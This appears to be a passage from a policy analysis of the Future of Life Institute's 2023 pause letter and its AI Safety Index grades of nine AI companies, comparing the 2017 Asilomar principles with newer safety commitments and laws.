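The protocols were meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from criminal trials. In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for this standard and cited the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But the passage it quoted requires only that AI systems do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet that weaker standard even though everyone knows some drivers will die in them, but they wouldn't meet a standard that required proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

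The confidence rule also doesn't explain why the pause should last six months. Under that rule, developers must wait until people are justifiably confident, however long that takes. Future of Life Institute staff accepted that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would build political will for them. The words "at least" in the letter allow for a longer halt, but they also mean that a lab agreeing to the pause would not have known when it could start again.

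### "That point is now"

FLI ended the same paragraph by quoting OpenAI's statement that "at some point" outsiders might need to review a future system before training began, and that the leading developers might need to agree on how fast they could increase the computing power used for new models. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

This quotation puts more pressure on OpenAI than principle 20 does, because OpenAI had written it only weeks earlier and it described two particular measures. OpenAI could accept principle 20 and insist that its care was commensurate, but it couldn't easily deny its own recent statement that outside review before training might be needed. It could dispute only the timing, and people could then reasonably ask why it should wait.

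Alexander had already pointed out this weakness in the statement. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat, while carrying on as usual until then. He found OpenAI's position more believable because there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast at first and become careful later. He was sceptical of those arguments, though, and wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans that said what would trigger its promises and what it would then do.

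OpenAI's sentence was not a commitment, because it said only that the measures "may be important" and gave no date or other trigger for them. The company could answer that the time had not yet come. FLI didn't name a threshold that GPT-4 had crossed either, and argued only in general terms that the systems were powerful and the race was out of control. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), gave a better reason for acting early. He wrote that even companies that took safety seriously were experimenting until their systems became "manifestly dangerous" and only then considering a pause, by which time it might be too late.

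FLI also asked for more than OpenAI had described, and its "We agree" obscured the difference between slowing down and stopping. A lab that used ten times as much computing power for each new model could limit the rate of growth by using only three times as much, and it would still be training a system more powerful than GPT-4. Independent review before training would also let training go ahead if the reviewers approved.

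Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI wrote that coordination between developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". This is firmer than the sentence FLI chose, which says "may" instead of "will likely". But it comes from a passage about the long term and AI that could speed up its own progress, so OpenAI could more easily have replied that it didn't apply yet.

The second quotation, from OpenAI's statement, applies to fewer developers. FLI also wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to pause, but they had not written that statement. Principle 20 covers every developer, which may be why FLI put it first.

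### Who signed

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with several heads of AI nonprofits and with outside experts, among them Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The principle it quoted came from a much larger group, since the Asilomar participants had revised the principles and voted on them.

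The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, more than 30,000 by March 2024, and 31,810 on the 2026 version of its web page. About 87% of that final total arrived in the first six weeks.

Some early signatures were false. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), people shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and others added names "incorrectly and maliciously". FLI then improved its checks and said the names at the top of the list were genuine. For its open letters, it now confirms signatories' email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. FLI says it marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration. The large totals are therefore less certain than the well-known names.

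Elon Musk, Tom Gruber, Roman Yampolskiy and Bengio signed both the 2017 principles and the 2023 letter. The Future of Life Institute had published comments by Yampolskiy and Bengio alongside the principles. Musk's xAI soon began competing with the labs he had asked to pause.

The heads of the leading labs did not sign the pause letter. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) names Altman and Hassabis among those who did not sign it but signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May. Yann LeCun, who had signed the Asilomar Principles in 2017, refused to sign the letter. Ilya Sutskever, Jeff Dean and Ray Kurzweil, who had also signed the principles, are not among the 111 signatories that FLI selected in May 2023 as the most prominent. FLI would almost certainly have included them if they had signed, but only the full list could confirm this.

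A few people at AI developers did sign. FLI's list of selected signatories includes Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind, the lab that Hassabis runs. One of the three, Victoria Krakovna, also co-founded FLI.

A missing signature doesn't always mean disagreement. Meyer notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google. But the lab leaders tended to sign statements that didn't require them to do anything in particular. Hassabis signed the principles in 2017 and the extinction statement in May 2023, but not the letter calling for his lab to stop training. Meyer suspected that the extinction statement's lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and for Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it left their options open.

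### Objections and FLI's replies

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers regard the total computation used to train a system as a good proxy for its power, so the pause could apply above some threshold. The institute didn't propose a specific threshold, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 had needed. A limit on computation also becomes less useful as developers learn to get better performance from less computation. But vagueness can't have been Altman's only objection. As Meyer remarks, the 22-word statement Altman signed in May is hardly more nuanced, but it doesn't mention a pause.

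LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. This didn't contradict his support for the 2017 principles. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes him as sceptical of existential risk, but principle 20 commits a signatory only to the view that advanced AI could bring profound change. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that he did not sign the May statement either.

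FLI addressed sceptics like him in its FAQ. It argued that no natural law prevents AI from matching the best humans at almost any task, and admitted that it might be wrong about how soon this would happen. It added that people could already misuse AI, whatever one thinks about AGI. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. The example supports regulating AI but is a poor argument for this pause, which would not have affected a specialised drug-design model.

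Some researchers whom FLI had cited in support also objected to the letter. Its footnote on the risks of AI begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. The four said the letter drew attention to hypothetical future systems and away from the harm that companies were already doing. When the extinction statement appeared in May, Bender tweeted that people should worry about these "real harms" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

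FLI replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported measures against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. The critics were right about the letter's main demand. The pause would have done little for people whom existing systems were already harming, because FLI stated that it did not cover products already on the market. The critics were less right about the rest of the letter, which mentions propaganda and lost jobs and calls for watermarking and for legal liability when AI causes harm.

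Many people feared that rivals, particularly in other countries, would catch up during a pause. FLI answered that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may be unable to control. The first claim is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten observes that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models only a few months after OpenAI. If leads are that short, a lab that paused alone could lose its lead in six months.

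FLI's better answer was that the labs should pause together. The letter calls for a "public and verifiable" pause that includes "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs can't agree quickly. FLI believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public promise would relieve that pressure. That is plausible, but the letter doesn't explain how labs could check on one another, and a lab that doubted its rivals would have had good reason to keep training.

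FLI cited the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, also held at Asilomar, as a precedent for a pause. Scientists had stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because of possible hazards. At the conference, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules that let others go ahead safely. FLI credited this with "huge progress in biotechnology".

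The 1970s halt in recombinant DNA research shows that a research field can stop and start again. But scientists in that field called for the halt themselves, and they had no product like ChatGPT to sell. In 2023, most of the people asking for a pause did not run the labs that would have had to stop, and those labs were competing for customers. In a review one year later, Aguirre acknowledged that the companies had not paused and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety "from the outside". The review doesn't mention the Asilomar principles.

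### Wallach's charge against OpenAI and Microsoft

In May 2023 Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, went further than FLI had. His commentary in Fortune ran under a headline accusing Silicon Valley of "knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles". He wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft knew that ChatGPT violated AI ethics principles such as those of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He didn't mention the Asilomar principles, which FLI had quoted two months earlier.

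UNESCO's member states adopted those principles in 2021, so Wallach was not accusing either company of breaking its own promise, and he did not identify which principle ChatGPT violated. As evidence that the companies knowingly violated the principles, he cited OpenAI's earlier refusal to release a version of GPT because it feared misuse. That refusal shows that OpenAI understood the danger, but not that it knew it was violating UNESCO's text, and it doesn't show what Microsoft knew. Wallach called the leaders of both companies "people of good intent", caught between their duty to shareholders and a wish to do the right thing.

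## How the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies

Since December 2024, FLI has given each leading AI company letter grades for safety practice in its AI Safety Index. It publishes the evidence behind the grades, so a company that disagrees can point to the evidence it disputes. Earlier charges were less specific. Wallach accused OpenAI and Microsoft of violating principles without identifying one, and in its pause letter, FLI accused every lab of poor planning without describing a failure at any of them.

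The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. FLI chose the companies and the indicators (the items of evidence on which it compares them), and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. It then asked seven outside experts to grade the companies and averaged their grades.

In a two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had told IEEE Spectrum that the first edition was meant "not to shame anybody", according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The two aims are compatible if a company can raise its grade by behaving better, which depends on what FLI grades.

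### Choosing what to grade

The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Each company receives one grade per domain, and no separate grades for indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks; user privacy; serious incidents; military use |
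| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures and reduces risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models; incident reports; positions on safety laws |

FLI relates these domains to the European Union's code of practice for AI and to a G7 reporting scheme. The domains overlap with the Asilomar principles, but FLI does not derive them from those principles. FLI took the indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such frameworks, and part of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman. Those parts of the Index therefore depend less on FLI's own opinions.

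Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern FLI directly. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI lists that statement among its own projects, so a company can lose marks for declining to support an FLI campaign. The statement indicator also fits poorly under Information Sharing, because a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still oppose a ban.

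The effect on the overall grade is probably small. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of the domain score and a thirtieth of the overall score. Improving from an F (0) to an A (4.0) on both would raise a company's domain score by 0.8 and its overall score by 0.13. That could still change a letter grade, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 in 2026. But FLI sets no fixed weights, so a reviewer may ignore both indicators.

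*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed the statement shortly before the winter 2025 edition. The signature did not obviously raise Z.ai's grade for information sharing, which was a C- in that edition and a D in the next. The indicator also covers whether the company itself endorsed the statement, and a chief executive might sign only as an individual.

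A wider objection is that FLI campaigns on matters it grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and one of its indicators covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state-level safety rules. Tegmark complained in FLI's announcement of that edition that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". A company might therefore lose marks from a political opponent for opposing a bill it sincerely considers badly drafted.

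FLI's main safeguard is to have outside reviewers do the scoring. Its staff can't lower a company's grade directly, but they still choose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. A reader who distrusts FLI on policy can check a domain where its campaigns matter less. In Risk Assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the top grade and Meta comes fourth. The same four companies hold the top four places overall, so their lead can't be due to the policy indicators.

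### Choosing companies and collecting evidence

FLI chose the nine companies partly from their rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, as of 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in advanced systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The French company Mistral appeared for the first time in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

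For each company, FLI staff gathered policies, research papers, technical reports on models, benchmark results and news coverage. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one set for each domain. The sheets also describe Chinese regulation, since Chinese companies may follow government standards, including drafts not yet in force, whereas American companies publish voluntary promises. Without this context, a reviewer might assume that a company is careless because it has published no promises.

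The same mistake can happen with any company that discloses little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to separate "poor transparency" from "poor strategy and implementation". Z.ai, which received an F for existential safety, reported in the survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published it, so reviewers could not judge how good it was.

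Arguably, reviewers should still mark companies down for silence, because outsiders have no reason to trust a plan they can't read and companies can easily fill gaps in the record by answering the survey. But an F then means that reviewers found no convincing evidence of care, which doesn't prove that the company took none. Reviewers differed on how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

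Grades can also be too generous, because FLI can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. A company could write an excellent policy, ignore it, and keep its good grade until an employee or a journalist exposed this. News coverage is a partial check. For instance, reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging it. This check works best on companies that journalists follow closely, so a less prominent firm may escape similar criticism.

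### How reviewers turn evidence into grades

The seven reviewers in 2026 were volunteers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise. The scale follows the American grade-point system, in which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. Written descriptions of each letter set absolute standards, so a company can't earn an A just by doing better than its rivals. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

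Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, so two reviewers who agree on the evidence can still give different grades. Suppose a company earns an A (4.0) for internal testing but a 0 for refusing all outside testing. A reviewer who weights the two equally would give it 2.0, a C. A reviewer who gives outside testing three times the weight would give it 1.0, a D.

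FLI admits to a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. It defends this discretion because it lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but if FLI, a campaigning organisation, set them, it would gain more influence over the results.

FLI also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may let reviewers be blunter, but it hides how far they agree. An A and an F average 2.0, as do two Cs, so a reader can't tell which pair produced a published C. FLI quotes some of the reviewers' comments without attribution, which reveals part of the disagreement. It could show more by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names.

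The choice of reviewers matters more when nobody can inspect their individual grades. FLI says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. For the first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it favoured academics over people from industry to avoid such conflicts. But some reviewers have worked with FLI or campaigned for similar causes. Stuart Russell, a reviewer in 2024, 2025 and 2026, advised FLI on the 2023 pause letter and signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who was on the 2024 panel. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Sneha Revanur is the president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

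Some reviewers also criticise the companies in public. On the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He was giving an opinion about evidence he had graded, and that opinion gives him no financial stake in the result. The institute would struggle to find qualified experts without views on AI risk.

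Even so, a panel with several members who fear an AI catastrophe probably grades more harshly than a panel of sceptics like Yann LeCun would. If the reviewers are equally harsh with every company, all the grades fall but the order stays the same, so the ranking is somewhat more reliable than the letter grades.

### Results of the four editions

Anthropic has had the highest score in every edition, but never a grade above C+.

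| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 7 | C (Anthropic) | F (Meta) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 6 | C+ (Anthropic) | F (Z.ai, DeepSeek) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) | D- (Alibaba Cloud) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 7 | C+ (Anthropic) | F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) |

The Future of Life Institute describes the Index as biannual and released the previous winter edition on 2 December 2025. As of 2 December 2026, its home page still listed only the Summer 2026 edition, so no winter 2026 edition had appeared.

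Axios' coverage of the 2026 results, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), led with the finding that large companies had weakened earlier safety commitments, including promises to pause development. The overall grades don't show this, since Anthropic's score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 between the last two editions.

The average scores in the table are also not fully comparable between editions, because the group of companies changed. The eight companies in the winter 2025 edition averaged 1.56, and the nine in the 2026 edition averaged 1.27, an apparent drop of 0.28. But Mistral was added in 2026 with 0.33, the lowest score. Without Mistral, the 2026 average is 1.39 and the drop is 0.16, so its addition accounts for more than two-fifths of the apparent decline.

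FLI also changed the indicators, using 42 in 2024, 35 in winter 2025 and 37 in 2026. The two newest indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain. Between the last two editions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved there, while Meta and DeepSeek got worse. Some of those changes may reflect the new indicators rather than different behaviour.

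FLI says it keeps the indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company's progress. That is a fair description of the last two editions, which share 35 indicators. The best comparison is therefore between the same company's grades in a domain whose indicators did not change. Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in both editions, and six of the eight companies got a lower grade in 2026, according to FLI's report and the domain table in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Google DeepMind stayed at C+, and Meta rose from D to D+.

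Even this comparison is imperfect, because two reviewers left after the winter edition and one joined. Reviewers may also expect more thorough testing as models become more capable, so a company could do the same work as before and receive a lower grade.

A change in letter grade can also exaggerate a small change in score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score only went from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers had graded one of the domains and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter more, the domain score would have risen by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03, enough to restore the C+. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to attribute to small differences in grading.

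Other scorecards of AI companies are also hard to compare from year to year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their main models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). For the 2025 index, the researchers added indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and they mention the changed criteria when comparing the two years.

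### The weakest domain

Companies do worst in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that can match or exceed people. Anthropic received a D+ in 2024, a D in winter 2025 and a D+ in 2026, and no company did better in any of those editions. In 2026 OpenAI also received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, while the other six companies failed. FLI writes in its summary that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but makes the results sound slightly better than they are.

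Reviewers consider four indicators in this domain: the company's published strategy, its monitoring of models that its staff use, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. An A requires an evidence-based strategy with "quantitative safeguards" and research plans for preventing a loss of control. A C requires a basic strategy and general preparedness. An F means the company has no credible strategy and either lacks safeguards or adds to the risk of catastrophe.

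FLI found no explicit strategy for controlling human-level AI at any of the nine companies, and no public plan that quantifies the risk of failure. The three leaders scored above F mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. FLI counted 46 relevant research publications by Anthropic from 2023 to May 2026, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud four, and the other companies none. These counts measure activity better than progress, since a minor paper counts as much as a major one.

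The reviewers wanted a plan likely to work, which is a higher standard than the minimum test of having a written plan. One described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate". Google DeepMind's long technical report on severe harm from highly capable AI would come close to passing the minimum test. It identifies four kinds of risk and proposes two lines of defence against a model with harmful aims of its own: measures within the model, and security around it in case those fail.

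Part of their doubt concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to have tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention" and that finding most problems is not enough. Developers do have to detect a problem before they can fix it, but the reviewer is right that detection isn't a strategy until the company has decided what to do with a model it can't fix.

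Russell has proposed a much more demanding test. In a comment on the winter 2025 edition, he asked companies to prove that they could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He wrote that they admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. No experiment could confirm a risk as low as one in a hundred million, so a company would have to argue from its understanding of how the system works, and that understanding is still poor.

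Russell may accept this. He wrote on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that guarantees of this kind didn't seem possible with the current approach to AI, which might be "a dead end". If so, no company that uses current methods can earn an A for existential safety, however careful it is. FLI's scale measures whether precautions are adequate, so if nobody knows how to make a technology safe, it is correct to give every company a low grade, though companies may call that unfair. A company that receives an F can still raise its grade, because the lower grades don't require a guarantee.

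News reports sometimes confuse the existential safety domain with the whole Index. Fortune's headline for Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) described the grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as grades on "an existential safety index". All three companies failed that domain, but each received a D overall.

### Working out Anthropic's grade

The table below converts each company's 2026 letter grades for the domains into numbers and compares their average with the score the Future of Life Institute published. The domain columns follow the order of the earlier list.

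| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Average of letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
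| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published 2.66, probably because FLI averages the domain scores before turning them into letters. For instance, if three reviewers give a company a B, a B- and a B- in one domain, the domain score is 2.8. The published letter would be B-, worth only 2.7, but the extra 0.1 would still count towards the overall score.

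FLI also appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3) but is graded C+, and xAI's 0.65 is close to a D- (0.7) but is graded F. If FLI rounds domain grades the same way, each letter stands for the lowest score that could earn it, and the average of a company's letters should never exceed its published score. The average is lower for all nine companies, which would be unlikely if FLI rounded to the nearest letter. If FLI does round down, Anthropic's letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. FLI describes how it averages grades but not how it rounds them, so this rule is an inference.

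FLI's report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage and a C in the table of results. The C is correct under the same rule, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios also reports a C.

Anthropic's C+ depends partly on FLI's decision to weight its six domains equally, so that planning for a possible catastrophe counts as much as sharing information. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's other five grades average 2.80, a B-. If existential safety counted for half of the total, the average would be 2.05, a C.

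Equal weights are easy to explain and leave FLI less room to favour a company. But they are a judgement about what matters, and a reader who agrees with principle 21's emphasis on catastrophic risks could reasonably prefer different weights. The choice of weights has less effect on the order of the leading companies. Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, whether existential safety makes up none, a sixth or half of the overall grade.

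An average can also hide a serious concern about one kind of conduct. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the top-ranked company was facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target a girls' school in Iran, where around 120 girls died in the strike. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that a human had made the final decision.

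Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but its B- for Current Harms was still the highest grade in that domain. Military use is one of the domain's nine indicators and, with equal weights, would make up less than 2% of the overall score.

The scores also don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. A customer choosing a chatbot would learn more about its safety from the benchmark results and incident records in the grading sheets than from the overall grade.

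Someone worried about catastrophe should look at the existential safety grade separately, because good grades elsewhere can outweigh a failure there. A company with an A in each of the other five domains and a zero for existential safety would average 3.33, a B+.

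## Whether to judge firms by the 2017 principles or by newer promises

FLI used an Asilomar principle to criticize AI labs in 2023, but it grades companies by other standards. None of the 37 indicators in its 2026 Index mentions the Asilomar AI Principles. Four mention newer agreements or statements, and another four cover companies' own safety frameworks.

Newer promises are usually the better basis for an accusation, because a named company made them and outsiders can check at least some of the details. But a company can often withdraw its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A critic can then ask whether whatever replaces it meets the 2017 principles.

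### The texts that the Index names

Through its Hiroshima process, the G7 asks companies to answer a long questionnaire on safety, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute records where the nine companies stand on each of these four texts.

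| Text | Took part or signed | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, Mistral; the three Chinese companies are based outside the G7 |
| EU code of practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter | Meta declined; DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud took no public position |
| Seoul commitments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Mistral | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
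| Superintelligence Statement | No company, though Z.ai's chief executive signed | All nine, as companies |

The Seoul commitments show that a specific promise is easier to check. Signatories agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Z.ai and Mistral signed, but neither had published a framework when FLI finished collecting evidence in June 2026, two years after the summit. Readers can see that gap without deciding what the 2017 principles mean by "commensurate" mitigation. Critics have also cited Google's Seoul signature in appeals to the company.

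Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some of its grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework.

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign the AI safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, so they can't be faulted for breaking them. Judging companies only by their promises therefore favors those that promise little. The Asilomar principles avoid this problem because a critic can apply them to any developer, whether or not it signed anything.

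### Matching the principles to the indicators

The principles and the indicators partly overlap. The table below matches six principles with the nearest indicators. These matches are inferred from the wording of both texts and are not FLI's own.

| Principle | Nearest indicators in 2026 | What the match misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Seoul commitments; incident reporting, which includes sharing information with other companies | Whether a company cut corners to keep up with a rival |
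| 6, Safety | Four benchmark indicators; outside testing before release; major safety incidents | Safety over a system's whole working life |
| 7, Failure Transparency | Incident reporting; response to major incidents | Whether anyone can explain why the harm happened |
| 20, Importance | Existential safety strategy | Planning for good changes; total resources |
| 21, Risks | Risk identification, analysis and treatment; existential safety strategy | Whether effort is in proportion to expected impact |
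| 23, Common Good | Company structure and mandate; existential safety strategy, which covers sharing the benefits of AI | Whose ethical ideals the company serves |

Principle 21 is most closely matched by the indicator for risk analysis, which assesses whether a company has turned its tolerance for each risk into measurable thresholds that trigger stated safeguards. A company that did this would largely settle how much effort counts as "commensurate" with a risk. But the reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so even the best frameworks give outsiders little to compare effort against.

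Principle 5 has the weakest match among the newer promises. FLI records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement is cooperation on safety, but a company could share every vulnerability it found and still shorten its tests to release a model before a rival.

### How the standards differ

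Four questions separate the standards: how specific they are, whom they cover, who can change them and who enforces them.

| Standard | How specific | Whom it covers | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Broad aims | People who signed | No stated procedure | Nobody |
| White House commitments (2023) | Named actions, but no measure of how much is enough | 16 companies | No company alone | Nobody |
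| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published framework with thresholds that each company sets | Companies that signed | No company alone | Nobody |
| A company's safety framework | Varies; some set detailed thresholds | One company | That company | The company, and the state where a law requires compliance |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Detailed measures | Companies that signed | No company alone | The EU, through the AI Act |
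| California's SB 53 (2025) | Duties to publish a framework and follow it | Large developers of the most advanced models | The legislature | The state |

Specific standards are often the easiest for a company to change. A company can include exact tests in its own framework and name the executive who decides, but it can also replace the framework. No company can rewrite the Asilomar principles, though this gives little protection because they contain no exact requirements.

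The Seoul commitments partly avoid this trade-off. Companies that signed them pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. A company that deletes a similar pledge from its own policy has still signed the Seoul text. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by raising them.

New laws only partly solve the problem. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. It may change the framework if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. California can therefore act against a company that ignores its framework, but has weaker grounds for acting against one that weakens the framework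 first. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which would make breaches harder to hide.

### What a check of the White House commitments found

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, security, watermarking, public reporting and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well all 16 companies had kept them.

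The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 if its documents showed it had met the indicator and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

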